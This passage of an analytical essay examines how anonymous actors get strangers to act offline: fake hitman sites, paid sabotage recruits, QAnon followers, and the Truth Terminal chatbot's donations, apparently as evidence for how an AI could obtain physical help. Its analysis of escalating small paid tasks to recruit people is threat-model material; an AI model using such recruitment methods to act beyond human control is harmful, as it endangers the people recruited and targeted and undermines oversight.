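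Yura admitted to a correspondent who said he represented law enforcement that he had no hitmen, and that once customers had sent their bitcoins he told them something had come up. He said he passed orders to the police because murder was wrong and because he did not want to be charged with conspiracy to murder if they caught him. A later message, supposedly from a former member of the gang, claimed that the site did kill for customers who paid and gave 80 per cent of the fee to the hitman, the same split that LockBit offered its affiliates. Nobody has produced any evidence for this claim. The US Department of Justice calls Besa Mafia a scam. It prosecuted a Nevada woman who had sent the site 12 bitcoins, then worth about $5,000, to have her former husband killed. She never got the money back, and a judge sentenced her to five years in prison.

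Yura did pay freelancers to write favourable posts about the site, and he paid at least one critic to take down his comments, according to a report that SOFREP republished. These people could do the work from a desk and had little to fear from the police.

### Monteiro's list

Monteiro first wrote about Besa Mafia as another fake. He then registered as "Boaty McBoatface", ordered a hit on the children's character Bob the Builder, and found a fault in the site that let him read other customers' messages. Some were jokes, but others contained real people's addresses, daily movements and photographs, as well as payment records. He took the messages to the National Crime Agency in 2016, but by his account little happened. From 2020 he worked with the British journalist Carl Miller, whose team traced the targets and made the podcast *Kill List*.

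Rhysider reported in 2025 that more than 900 people had appeared on the list. Vice's *The Alleged Scammers Behind the Most Notorious Murder for Hire Site* mentions thousands of orders, which may include pranks and enquiries that went nowhere. Miller said in *Kill List*, a 2025 conference talk, that the team had disclosed more than 175 orders. The latest count, which Miller gave in *The Criminal Internet*, is 34 arrests, 28 convictions and over 180 years of prison sentences, the same as in the talk. Monteiro gave a higher figure of almost 40 convictions in *Murder plots are infohazards* (2025), probably because of cases that predate the podcast. In 2018, for instance, he worked with CBS News, which told the police about some 20 plots, leading to arrests in two US states and two other countries. He also wrote that he still had about 800 names to investigate.

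The sites took in less money than one might expect from these numbers. Romanian prosecutors, who arrested five men at the request of the United States, put the damage at about €500,000. Cybercrime Magazine's *How a British journalist exposed a hitman-for-hire website* (2025) cites The Times's estimate of more than £400,000. Vice puts the usual fee at $5,000 to $20,000. With the euro at about $1.10, €500,000 would be between 27 and 110 full payments, so most people who placed an order can't have paid in full. One young Californian paid less than $5 towards a hit on his stepmother, according to Longreads, and still received a three-year sentence. Yura may have made much more than the prosecutors' total implies if he kept his early bitcoins.

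The largest payment Miller's team saw, more than $50,000, came from a doctor in Washington state. He wanted someone to kidnap his wife and force her to call off their divorce. FBI agents found his username and password for the site on a note in a safe that only his thumbprint could open. He is serving about eight years in prison.

Miller also had trouble getting people to cooperate, although he was telling the truth and asking for nothing. He phoned one to two dozen people on the list to warn them. Most did not answer, and those who did usually took him for a fraudster and hung up. One told him to "leave me to face my dangers". The team got through to people only when it sent local journalists to their doors.

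The operation came back after the Romanian arrests, and Monteiro believed it was still running in 2025, though he had lost his access by then. Longreads says some murder sites are genuine but names no killing by one. In one of a few deaths that remain troubling, a 21-year-old American serviceman died of a gunshot wound in 2018, weeks after someone paid about $5,500 for his murder. The police knew about the order but ruled the death a suicide, a finding his father questions.

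### The customer who killed his wife himself

Stephen Allwine, a church deacon in Minnesota, ordered the murder of his wife, Amy, in 2016. Rhysider puts his payment at $12,000 and Monteiro at $15,000. The hitman never came. Vice's *A Fake Dark Web Hitman Site is Linked to a Real Murder* reports that the FBI was following the leaked messages closely. Agents told the couple in person that somebody had paid to have Amy killed, but they did not suspect Stephen.

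That November he drugged her, shot her and told the police she had killed herself. Miller says the officer at the house knew nothing about the order and was about to close the scene when something made him hesitate. He tested for cleaned-up blood and found a great deal. Investigators later matched a bitcoin wallet on Allwine's computer to the payment. A jury convicted him of first-degree murder, and he is serving life without parole.

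Yura had meanwhile paid a blogger to accuse Monteiro of owning the site. Monteiro believes that these posts are why British police broke down his door and arrested him soon after the murder. They let him go. If Monteiro is right, Yura used a few paid blog posts to get police officers he could not have hired to act against his critic, because they believed they were catching a criminal.

Other customers have also looked for help locally. ICE, the US immigration and customs agency, describes an indictment alleging that a woman who had used a scam site later texted her target's neighbour, offering him $10,000 for the murder. The fraud may have delayed some killings, but the customers still wanted someone dead. According to Harper's *Click Here to Kill* (2019), police in Minnesota told a recent school graduate in 2018 that someone had ordered her murder for a little over $5,000. She was not much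 reassured by knowing that the site was a fraud.

### Ross Ulbricht's $730,000

Some people who pay for murders online know a great deal about anonymous trade, as Ross Ulbricht did. He founded Silk Road and ran it under the name "Dread Pirate Roberts". He earned tens of millions of dollars in commissions from the site, according to a Justice Department statement quoted in Sophos' *Italian charged with hiring dark web hitman to murder his ex-girlfriend*.

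US prosecutors said that in early 2013 Ulbricht paid $80,000 for the murder of an employee he suspected of stealing. The man he hired was an undercover Drug Enforcement Administration agent, who sent him staged photographs of the body. (The agent later went to prison for crimes that included taking bitcoins during the investigation.) That spring a Silk Road user threatened to publish customers' details. Ulbricht paid about $150,000 in bitcoin to someone who claimed to belong to the Hells Angels motorcycle gang and promised to kill the blackmailer in Canada. He then paid about $500,000 for four more murders. Canadian police found no record of any such deaths. One swindler may have invented the blackmailer, the hitman and the victims.

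No jury ruled on these payments, and Ulbricht's lawyers disputed that he had ordered any killings, but the judge took the payments into account when she sentenced him to life in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2025. If the prosecutors were right, Ulbricht paid $730,000 for six murders, none of which took place. Although he had built a market where strangers could trust one another to deliver drugs, he had no better way than Yura's customers to find out whom he was paying.

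### What the advertisements promise

In *An Assessment of Hitmen and Contracted Violence Providers Operating Online*, the criminologists Roddy and Holt (2020) studied how sellers of contract violence try to look believable. Between August 2018 and September 2019, they collected 24 websites that openly advertised such violence, 20 on the dark web and four on the ordinary web. They saved every page and sorted the claims and prices by hand.

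Eleven sellers claimed a military background, and seven claimed ties to the mafia or other criminals. Fourteen said they had a network of killers. Five advertised for recruits, and two of those asked applicants for a video of themselves shooting. Only five offered proof that they had done the job. One pointed to news reports of unsolved killings, and another argued that it couldn't be a police trap because it didn't know its customers' names and so couldn't arrest them. Eighteen wanted money in advance, nine offered escrow, and only three mentioned refunds. One seller complained about time-wasters and had begun charging $250 for a consultation.

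| Service advertised | Number of prices | Lowest | Median | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-end killing | 7 | $5,000 | $12,500 | $23,302 | $77,117 |
| Standard killing | 1 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Professional killing | 3 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $53,333 | $120,000 |

Roddy and Holt compare these prices with earlier research on murders arranged in person, which put the average at roughly $11,000 to $18,000. They suggest that online customers may pay a premium for anonymity and apparent legitimacy. The figures only weakly support this, because the median price for a low-end killing falls within the offline range and a few very high prices pull up the average. Two of the three professional prices must be $20,000, far below their average of $53,333.

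The two sets of prices are also hard to compare, because the offline figures come from payments in murder cases, whereas anyone can post any price on a website. Roddy and Holt did not contact a seller or trace a sale. They write that the sellers' efforts to look legitimate run contrary to press reports that all such advertisements are false, but a fraudster has at least as much reason to look legitimate as a killer does. They acknowledge that unusually high prices can be a sign of fraud. Their study is good evidence of what sellers think customers want to hear, but it can't establish whether any of the sellers would kill. The Hustle's *‘Hitmen’ for hire invade the dark web* notes that nobody has connected the 24 sites with a real murder.

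### Why the trade fails

A seller who is paid in advance keeps the fee whether or not he commits the murder. He therefore has a reason to keep his word only if the future business a satisfied customer would bring him is worth more than the expense and risk of the murder, including the risk of life in prison.

It often is for a drug dealer on a darknet market, whose customers come back every month and can start with a small order, see what arrives and post a review. A person who wants a murder rarely wants a second one and can't test the seller with a small order first. Any customer who posted a review, satisfied or not, would be confessing to a crime. *v* is therefore close to zero, and *c* is very large.

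Cheated customers can't sue or go to the police, so they stay silent, which makes the next fraud easier. Commenters defending Besa Mafia under Ormsby's article cited the lack of complaints as proof that the site had carried out its orders.

A real killer would have little reason to advertise on such a site, because his customers might be police officers, and customers have the same fear about him. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how a market for used cars can collapse when buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, because owners of good cars won't sell at the price that wary buyers will pay. Real killers have even more reason to stay out of this market, which leaves it to fraudsters and detectives. Rhysider concluded that every hitman site he had come across belonged to one or the other.

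People who arrange a murder in person avoid some of this by going through people they know. Roddy and Holt cite research showing that a customer usually asks a friend to find someone, or approaches a person he already knows or knows to be violent. Most of the killers are amateurs. Each side has some idea who the other is and where he lives, which makes the promise more believable but also lets either of them name the other to the police.

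### The burning cars

Yura claimed to have got physical help from strangers at least a few times. Monteiro received a video that began with somebody setting fire to a piece of paper with his blog's address on it, then cut to a burning car. In 2016 an emailer who claimed to be one of the site's administrators told Dissent, who runs a website about data breaches, that newly registered gang members had burned cars and "harmed people really bad". Dissent published the message in *Besa Mafia* (2016) but could not verify it.

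Whoever wrote it wanted people to believe in the site, and nothing supports the claim about injuries. The claim about burned cars is more plausible. Somebody filmed the paper with Monteiro's address on it, and the reporter whose article SOFREP republished also wrote that the site had got people to burn cars. Monteiro says that other critics received similar videos. The Express Tribune calls the videos staged, which may mean only that the fires were set for show and not to attack anyone's property. It is unclear whose cars they were and whether Yura paid for the fires. The recruits may have been trying out for work that did not exist, since Yura invited would-be hitmen to register and asked them for a deposit.

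If that is what happened, Yura could get a stranger to burn a car because he could watch the result on film and because the recruit hoped for something better later.

### Shootings and fires that strangers did carry out

At about two in the morning on 2 January 2022, Patrick McGovern-Allen and an accomplice fired at least eight shots into a house in West Chester, Pennsylvania. Nobody was hurt. KrebsOnSecurity obtained the video they had made as proof for their customer, in which McGovern-Allen shouts the name of the person supposedly responsible. NewsNation's *Violence-for-hire* reports that someone had allegedly recruited him online, and that the person who paid was still free. McGovern-Allen later received a 13-year sentence. The customer had asked for an act that a short video could prove, and such jobs circulated among young online criminals who already knew one another by nickname.

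In Europe the trade is much larger. Macau Daily Times' *Organized crime* (2026) reported in April that a task force at Europol, the European Union's police agency, had made 280 arrests over violence for hire. Sweden leads the task force, which began work in April 2025. Of the first 193 people arrested, Europol said 63 had allegedly carried out or planned attacks, 84 were recruiters, 40 had helped in other ways and six had ordered the violence. Arrest figures partly reflect whom the police can catch, but the business clearly involves many recruiters as well as customers and websites.

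Swedish gangs offer shootings and bombings in messaging apps, often to teenagers. Some recruits have been under 15, which was then the age of criminal responsibility in Sweden. Swedish prosecutors counted 102 murder cases with a suspect under 15 in the first eight months of 2024, up from 31 in the same months of 2023. A boy who accepts such a job may never meet the person who ordered it, but he usually knows the gang is real because its killings are in the news. Gang members or their contacts in Sweden can give him practical help and can threaten him or his family if he changes his mind. The Texan had noticed that Yura could neither give such help nor carry out such threats.

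Russian intelligence services often begin with tasks that hardly seem criminal. In Poland, recruits who answered offers on the messaging app Telegram first earned a few dollars for putting up political leaflets. The recruiters later asked them to install cameras beside railway lines that carried aid to Ukraine, and eventually to derail a train. Police arrested them before they could derail one, and in December 2023 a court in Lublin convicted 14 people. Starting with small tasks let the recruiters test who was reliable without risking much money. It also gave the recruits some evidence that the stranger would pay, and made each request only a little worse than the last. The Kremlin denies organizing sabotage in Europe.

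Dylan Earl, a small-time drug dealer from the English Midlands, was 20 when he offered his services over Telegram to an account linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization. He found other men through people he knew, so the account had to persuade only him. In March 2024 the men burned down part of a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. In October 2025 a judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison.

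The prosecutors' evidence included a reply sent from the account after the fire, which complained that Earl had acted too soon and without approval, and said it would be impossible to pay him for the job. Earl had no way to force payment, just as Yura's customers had no way to get their bitcoins back. Earl later discussed attacking a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair.

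## QAnon and offline action by followers of an anonymous poster

Some followers of the anonymous poster known as "Q" swore an oath on camera at Q's request, ran for Congress with Q's slogans or committed crimes after reading Q's posts. Q offered them no pay, whereas Dylan Earl and the men who burned the London warehouse expected to be paid. Followers of the movement, called QAnon, believe that a ring of Satan-worshipping paedophiles controls the American government and media and that Donald Trump is secretly fighting it. They look forward to "the Storm", when the military will arrest the ring's members and try them at Guantánamo Bay.

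Q clearly influenced these people, but it is much less certain that Q could direct what they did. An actor that needs someone to rent a building or carry a parcel has little use for followers who each do something different.

### A code instead of a name

Q's messages first appeared in October 2017 on 4chan, a message board where most people post anonymously. Q soon moved to 8chan, a similar site that later became 8kun. Q claimed to have a high-level security clearance and posted thousands of messages, which followers call "drops".

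Readers recognized Q by a tripcode, a short code that the site generates from a poster's password and displays beside the message. Typing the same password again produces the same code, so readers can tell that two messages come from the same account. The code doesn't reveal who typed the password, or even show that the same person is still typing it, because people can share, guess or steal a password. Q used ten tripcodes in all (Cafiero and Camps, 2023, *Who could be behind QAnon?*). Paul Furber, one of Q's first promoters, came to regard a message posted after the move to 8chan as the last authentic one. The movement kept growing under the later codes.

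### The promoters and the readers

Most of Q's eventual followers never used 4chan. NBC reporters, whose findings Cafiero and Camps summarize, traced Q's success to three promoters: Furber, Coleman Rogers and Tracy Diaz, known online as Tracy Beanz. Diaz made YouTube videos about the drops, and the three set up a Reddit forum, which newcomers found much easier to use than the message boards.

From there the story reached the largest platforms. ISD's *The Genesis of a Conspiracy Theory* (2020) counted 69.5 million tweets, 487,000 Facebook posts and 282,000 Instagram posts containing QAnon phrases between October 2017 and June 2020. Those totals include posts arguing against QAnon, so they measure attention better than support. The numbers rose sharply in March 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. An analysis reported by PolitiFact found that membership of ten large QAnon groups on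 Facebook grew by nearly 600 per cent between March and July.

Cafiero and Camps describe Q's early drops as mostly questions, written in a clipped, telegram-like style. Followers looked for the answers in the news and posted what they found without pay, much as some people have since spread the messages of AI personas. They could fit almost any event into the theory this way. Michael Flynn, Trump's first national security adviser, pleaded guilty in 2017 to lying to the FBI. Followers who thought him a hero decided that he had only pretended to plead guilty in order to infiltrate the enemy, as the writer Mike Rothschild told CNN (2020). It was hard to catch Q in a lie about such events because Q had often only asked a question.

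The promoters depended on the platforms, and in July 2020 Twitter acted against them, banning some 7,000 accounts. Another 150,000 faced suspension. Daily uses of the main QAnon hashtags fell from about 80,000 to 20,000, according to research reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), and followers' replacement hashtags never reached 2,000 a day. Discussion of QAnon was harder to suppress, and Jackson, Gorman and Nakatsuka, in *QAnon on Twitter*, collected about 165,000 related tweets the day before the announcement, more than 650,000 that day and 185,000 the day after.

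### Who wrote the drops

Some followers thought Q was Flynn or Trump. Cafiero and Camps tested both, along with 11 other candidates. These included the three promoters, Trump's wife, one of his sons, 8chan's owner Jim Watkins, and Watkins's son Ron, who helped run the site.

Cafiero and Camps collected each candidate's tweets, articles and forum posts, removed quotations, and cut the rest into samples of 1,000 words. They then trained a program on how often each candidate used every sequence of three characters. Ron Watkins, for example, stood out for "nyb" and "ybo", which both occur in "anybody". Such sequences reflect habits that writers rarely notice, and they can be counted even in sentences as short as Q's. To check the program, they held back one sample at a time, trained it on the others and had it identify the author of the one left out. It was right for about 98 per cent of 282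 samples. They then moved a 1,000-word window through the drops in date order, 200 words at a time, and scored each window against every candidate.

Ron Watkins had by far the highest score for most of the drops. Furber led in the earliest period, on 4chan. After the move to 8chan, the two men's scores were close for a while, and Watkins took the lead at about the point where Furber thought the authentic drops ended. Cafiero and Camps conclude that the two could have written the drops in succession. Both men have denied being Q.

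The evidence against Furber is the weaker of the two. When Cafiero and Camps repeated the analysis on a smaller and more uniform set of texts, he was no longer the leading candidate for author of the early drops. They trust the larger set more because the smaller one left out a book by Furber, and without it the program recognized him mainly by his swearing and racist insults. That is a fair defence, but the book is about Q, and Furber may have picked up some of the drops' style after years of reading them.

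The method only ranks the listed candidates, so it also can't rule out an author nobody thought to include. The 98 per cent is less reassuring than it looks because it comes from the candidates' ordinary writing, which the drops don't resemble.

The Swiss firm OrphAnalytics had already concluded in 2020 that two authors probably wrote the drops, one after the other. However, an investigator who examined the pictures Q posted found that most came from a single Asian time zone and that one camera had taken all the original photographs, which suggests one author throughout. None of this work found good evidence that Q was a government insider. If Q was not, followers trusted an insider who did not exist, whereas Satoshi's helpers could check the code regardless of who had written it.

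### The oath

On 24 June 2020, Q made an unusually clear request. In a post quoted in The Intercept's *The Digital General* (2021), Q told followers to "take the oath and serve your country" as "digital soldiers". The oath had the same wording as the one members of Congress take. Followers added "Where we go one, we go all", a line from the 1996 film *White Squall*, and posted videos of themselves reciting the oath.

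The Daily Beast's *Michael Flynn Finally Embraces His Q Cult Following* describes the resulting oath-taking as a viral craze. Jo Rae Perkins, the Republican candidate for the US Senate in Oregon, took the oath within days and called herself one of "thousands" of digital soldiers. Flynn posted his own version on 4 July, and in three days it had 1.8 million views and more than 10,500 replies, some containing other people's oaths. His lawyer said that neither she nor Flynn knew Q, and that he only wanted to encourage good citizenship.

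No reliable count exists of the people who complied. Perkins's "thousands" is plausible, but she was a supporter speaking loosely, and the 1.8 million only watched. As a rough check, researchers found at least 2,700 posts from between 2018 and January 2021 with the hashtag #digitalsoldiers on Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters. Even if each post came from a different person, that would be a tiny share of the people who had read about Q.

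LockBitSupp had to offer $1,000 each to get about twenty people tattooed, while Q got far more people to recite an oath on camera without paying them. But Q asked for much less, since the oath took under a minute, left no mark, and was mostly something a patriotic American could say sincerely. Flynn had also used the phrase "digital soldiers" in a speech in November 2016, almost a year before Q's first drop, so Q was inviting followers to join something they already admired.

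### Rallies, candidates and donations

QAnon supporters waved signs and wore clothes with a "Q" on them at Trump's rallies. The Washington Examiner's *Michael Flynn recites oath of office using slogan associated with QAnon* calls their presence small but noticeable. Jackson and colleagues cite a count of 97 supporters who ran for Congress in the 2020 elections, two of whom won. The candidates gave up far more time than the oath-takers did, but people run for many reasons, and the count doesn't show that Q persuaded any of them to run.

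Politicians with an organization were better able than Q to use this enthusiasm. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How the Trump campaign came to court QAnon* (2020) reports that the campaign's director of press communications appeared on a QAnon programme and urged listeners to sign up for the campaign's training. The campaign could offer them a course, a date and somebody to report to, none of which Q had.

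Money also went to people whose identities were known. The Intercept found that a "Digital Soldiers Conference" planned for Atlanta in September 2019 advertised tickets from $99 to $2,500 and promised most of the proceeds to Flynn's legal defence fund. Flynn reportedly owed his lawyers about $4.6 million. He apparently withdrew from the conference after a magazine reported its connection with QAnon. He also applied to register "Digital Soldiers" as a trademark, and a related website sold T-shirts at $32 each. Q is not known to have received any of this money. If Ron Watkins did write the drops, though, the visitors they brought to his father's website may have been a sufficient reward.

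### Crimes

The best data on QAnon crime come from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. Its *QAnon Crime Maps* counts people who committed an offence in the United States that led to their arrest, indictment or death. Public documents must also support a reasonable suspicion that belief in QAnon, or in an earlier story called Pizzagate, was at least part of the motive. These criteria are broad, since QAnon need not have been the main motive and some defendants had yet to stand trial.

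START's *QAnon Offenders in the United States* (2021) lists 61 offenders up to 1 March 2021. Thirty-one took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, and 32, including two of the Capitol attackers, committed crimes on other occasions. VOA reports a higher START count of 66 offenders, 34 of whom were at the Capitol.

Cafiero and Camps repeat a claim that belief in QAnon was the main thing, apart from politics, that people arrested over the Capitol attack shared. START's figures give this claim little support. Known QAnon followers made up about a tenth of the roughly 300 people prosecutors had charged by the beginning of March. Others charged may have been followers without leaving any public trace of their beliefs.

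START found documented mental health concerns in 68 per cent of the 32 offenders who committed crimes apart from the Capitol attack, including all three who had killed someone. About 44 per cent of the 32 had turned to extremism after a traumatic event such as abuse or the death of a relative. For five of the six women, the trauma involved the abuse of their children by a partner or family member, and START thinks a story about rescuing children drew them in.

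Kiowa County Press' *Many QAnon followers report having mental health diagnoses* compares the figures for offenders with a rate of 19 per cent among all Americans. The gap is probably real, but the comparison exaggerates it. START counted any concern mentioned in court records and other public sources, which is a looser standard than a diagnosis. Courts also look into defendants' mental health far more often than anyone looks into the general public's. The percentages also leave out offenders for whom START had no information.

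Jensen and Kane, the START researchers who compiled these data, extended the count to 100 offenders in *QAnon-inspired violence in the United States* (2021). They argue that QAnon is dangerous but not a traditional terrorist threat, because its offenders lacked the motivation and ability to carry out terrorist attacks. Much of the violence was against people close to the offenders, including their own children, and did nothing to bring about the arrests that Q had promised.

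### The bridge at the Hoover Dam

On 15 June 2018 Matthew Wright, a 30-year-old from Henderson, Nevada, parked a homemade armoured truck across the highway bridge beside the Hoover Dam. He had a rifle and a handgun and held a sign demanding that the government "release the OIG report".

The Office of the Inspector General (OIG), which investigates misconduct within the Justice Department, had published its report on the FBI's handling of the Hillary Clinton email inquiry the day before. QAnon followers believed that an uncensored version existed and would expose the "deep state", their name for the conspirators inside the government. Wright blocked the road for about 90 minutes, then drove into Arizona, where police arrested him. In a video recorded in the truck, he complained that Trump had not locked up the people he had promised to. Wright later pleaded guilty to making a terrorist threat,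 among other charges, and a judge sentenced him to nearly eight years in prison.

Wright got his belief in a hidden report from the QAnon community, but he chose the bridge, the truck and the guns himself. His demand also embarrassed the movement. Q's followers were supposed to trust that Trump had everything under control, but Wright was threatening people with violence because he had lost patience with Trump.

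### Inspiring people and directing them

A leader directs people if a different request would have led them to act differently. Q directed the oath-takers in this sense, because they would probably not have recited those words that week without Q's post of 24 June. Q did not direct Wright's blockade in this sense, or most of the crimes in START's data. Q seldom asked followers for a specific act, and one of Q's best-known slogans, "trust the plan", meant that they should wait.

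The attack on the Capitol was the largest event in which QAnon followers broke the law, but the followers who went were answering an invitation from President Trump, not a call from Q. Q had stopped posting on 8 December 2020, according to Mapping Militants, a research project on extremist groups. Eleven days later, Trump first invited his supporters to Washington for 6 January.

Some of Q's followers might have acted even if Q had never existed. Pizzagate inspired two of START's 61 offenders to commit their crimes in 2016, before Q's first post. Trump already had millions of devoted supporters, some of whom believed that his opponents abused children. Q gave them an ongoing story to follow and a sense of taking part, but an anonymous actor with an unfamiliar cause couldn't count on finding such an audience.

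Inspiration can still do harm. START found that two-thirds of the offenders whose timelines it could establish committed a crime or were arrested less than a year after their first known contact with extremist views. That might satisfy an actor who wanted only disorder, but not one who wanted a machine installed in a particular building. Q might have obtained more by asking for more, since Q, like Satoshi, rarely tested how far people would go.

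### Belief after the failures and the silence

Q's predictions repeatedly failed, but the movement did not collapse. The first drops said that Clinton's arrest was imminent, and the military tribunals that followers expected in January 2019 never took place. Joe Biden became president in January 2021 while Q was silent, and Q did not post again until 24 June 2022.

Polls by PRRI, an American research institute, suggest that QAnon beliefs spread. PRRI asks people whether they agree with three statements: that Satan-worshipping paedophiles control the government, media and finance; that a storm will soon sweep away the elites and restore the rightful leaders; and that true patriots may have to resort to violence to save the country. It counts those who generally agree as "QAnon believers". PRRI's *QAnon Beliefs Have Increased Since 2021* reports that believers rose from 14 per cent of the population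 in March 2021 to 18 per cent a year later, a period in which Q posted nothing. Over the same period, the share who completely rejected all three statements fell from 40 to 30 per cent. By 2023 believers had reached 23 per cent, according to FFRF, a group that campaigns for the separation of church and state.

These people may not be followers of Q, because none of the statements mentions Q and someone who has never heard of Q could agree with all of them. Agreement with the statement about the storm rose most, from 20 to 27 per cent, but some respondents may simply have been hoping for a change of government. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads out, though PRRI argues that this is less of a problem with statements this extreme.

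Even with a generous allowance for such errors, far more people believed in QAnon than acted on it. PRRI's *The Persistence of QAnon* (2022) put believers at 16 per cent of US adults across 2021, or about 41 million people. Jensen and Kane's 100 offenders would be one in 410,000 of them. If only one believer in a hundred had ever read a drop, the offenders would still be one in 4,100 of those readers.

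The 23 per cent figure is three years old, and belief may have changed a good deal since Trump returned to office in January 2025. In August and September 2025, PRRI (2025) asked about a related subject, the controversy over releasing government files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who sexually abused girls and had powerful friends. Nineteen per cent of Americans called it a critical issue, and 45 per cent said it was not that important. But interest in the files is a poor measure of belief in QAnon, because Epstein's crimes were real.

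## Truth Terminal and its donors

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts jokes and obscenities on X (formerly Twitter). In October 2024 it had about 63,000 followers, and its cryptocurrency wallet was worth nearly half a million dollars. Three months later the wallet was worth $43 million on paper. Q, by contrast, had an enormous audience but no known income. Truth Terminal's donors believed they were giving to a piece of software, or enjoyed pretending they were. But Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand designer, had built the chatbot, chose among its outputs and held the keys to its wallet, so people disagree about how much of this the software caused.

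### From two chatbots to an account on X

In early 2024 Ayrey spent his evenings in long conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a language model made by Anthropic. To free up some time, he connected two copies so that they could talk without him. He had talked with one copy at length about consciousness, while the other simulated a computer taking typed commands. He published the conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms. The online magazine Pirate Wires counts 9,000 of them.

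*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) describes a similar prompt given to the same model. Shanahan typed commands to an imaginary computer with godlike powers, and Claude made up the computer's replies. After a few exchanges, Claude readily played gods and prophets. Shanahan and Singler suggest thinking of the model as an actor in a role and see little reason to take its requests for help at face value.

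In one of Ayrey's conversations, the two copies invented a mock religion about "goatse", an obscene picture that pranksters spread around the early internet. In the middle of the year he trained another model on his own exchanges with Claude. He used Llama 70B, a model anyone can download, and about 500 megabytes of data, according to Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. He wanted a copy of himself, but a coding error filled the training data with moments when Claude had refused his requests. The resulting chatbot was crude, attention-seeking and fixated on goatse. Ayrey gave it an account on X. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* dates its first posts to June 2024, while Pirate Wires dates them to July.

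### Andreessen's grant

Marc Andreessen, a billionaire whose firm, a16z, invests in technology and cryptocurrency, was one of the account's first followers. Ettinger's *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion* reports that in July the account posted about a conversation on whether Andreessen might buy the bot and release it. Andreessen offered a grant instead. The bot's reply listed a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" and a little money for its creator. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that Andreessen sent 0.866 bitcoin, worth just over $50,000, on 9 or 10 July, and that Ayrey confirmed it had arrived.

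MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* reports that when Andreessen asked for a wallet to send the payment to, the bot gave him a bitcoin address it had made up. Ayrey then created a real wallet and corrected the post. This account is plausible because a language model can easily write something that looks like an address but has practically no chance of guessing a matching private key. Arkham (2024), a company that traces cryptocurrency, also reports that people had to help set up the bot's wallet.

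MDZ also says, probably wrongly, that coins sent to the invented address would have been lost forever. A bitcoin address ends in a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest, and a made-up address has at most about a one in a billion chance of passing the check. Andreessen's software would almost certainly have blocked the payment, unless the model had repeated a stranger's real address from its training data. In either case, the bot could not have received the grant without Ayrey.

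According to Ettinger, whoever controlled the wallet soon moved most of the bitcoin through a series of other wallets. MDZ reports that the first purchase was from Ayrey, who received $1,000 for giving the bot access to an image generator.

### A stranger's coin

In October an anonymous user created a memecoin called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can issue one. The name came from the bot's posts, but Ayrey said that neither he nor the bot had made the coin. The bot endorsed it almost immediately. Protos reports that GOAT's market value was more than $150 million by 14 October and $225 million by the next day. The Information reports that it passed $500 million within ten days, and Pirate Wires reports that it eventually reached $1.3 billion.

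According to *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026), Pump.fun sells each new coin along a "bonding curve", a formula that raises the price with every purchase. Anyone who bought GOAT early therefore had a strong reason to get it noticed. Holders began posting at the bot, and the price jumped when the bot posted about the coin. Many holders then sent the bot some of their coins.

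Fans and scammers later made thousands of other coins in the bot's honour and gave it some of those too. One of them, Fartcoin, reached a market value of $2.4 billion in January 2025.

### The grant, the coin, the wallet and the sale

A post that went viral in mid-October claimed, as Ettinger reads it, that the AI was essentially worth $150 million. That was the value of all GOAT tokens, and other people owned most of them.

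| Sum | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's grant | 9 or 10 July 2024 | just over $50,000 |
| Market value of all GOAT | 16 October 2024 | over $250 million |
| Paper value of the wallet | 16 October 2024 | just under $500,000 |
| Paper value of the wallet | late January 2025 | $43 million |
| Fartcoin sold from the wallet | 21 January 2025 | 15 million coins, quoted at about $25 million |

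On 16 October the wallet was worth about 0.2 per cent of the total value of all GOAT. This is consistent with IQ.wiki's figure of 1.93 million GOAT for the bot's holding, since about a billion of the coins exist.

Fartcoin took Truth Terminal's wallet past $1 million on 18 October, according to The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024). A week later Fartcoin lost more than 30 per cent of its value in a day. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) instead describes the bot as having received a wallet of GOAT and promoted that coin until the wallet was worth over $1 million.

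Vasileva reports in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* that the wallet held more than 500 different coins by late January 2025. Over $25 million of the $43 million came from a single donated holding of 90,000 BORI, or about $278 a coin. MDZ says the AI earned $66 million but doesn't date the figure.

### Why the wallet could not fetch its quoted price

A coin's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of coins. A few small trades can set that price, so the market value can be far more than people have paid for the coins.

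Suppose there are a billion coins priced at 30 cents each, for a market value of $300 million. They trade through a pool, a program that holds 10 million of the coins and $3 million worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana network on which GOAT runs. The program adjusts the price so that the number of coins in the pool multiplied by the amount of SOL stays constant. If the pool holds *N* coins and the price is *P*, somebody who sells *n* coins receives

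*n* × *P* / (1 + *n* / *N*)

Selling 10 million coins, quoted at $3 million, would bring in $1.5 million. It would also cut the price to 7.5 cents and the market value to $75 million. Selling 100 million coins, quoted at $30 million, would bring in only $2.7 million. A holder can't take out more than the $3 million in the pool, however many coins he has, unless new buyers put money in.

The bot's GOAT and Fartcoin were easier to sell than most of the other coins in its wallet, because both traded in several places and attracted new buyers every day. Vasileva writes that selling most of the others would essentially have killed the projects behind them.

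According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, Ayrey and the finance committee he had set up for the bot sold 15 million Fartcoin privately on 21 January 2025 to an anonymous buyer, who had to agree not to resell in a way that would affect the price. Amaral (2025) reports in *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million* that the price still fell 13 per cent in a day after the news came out.

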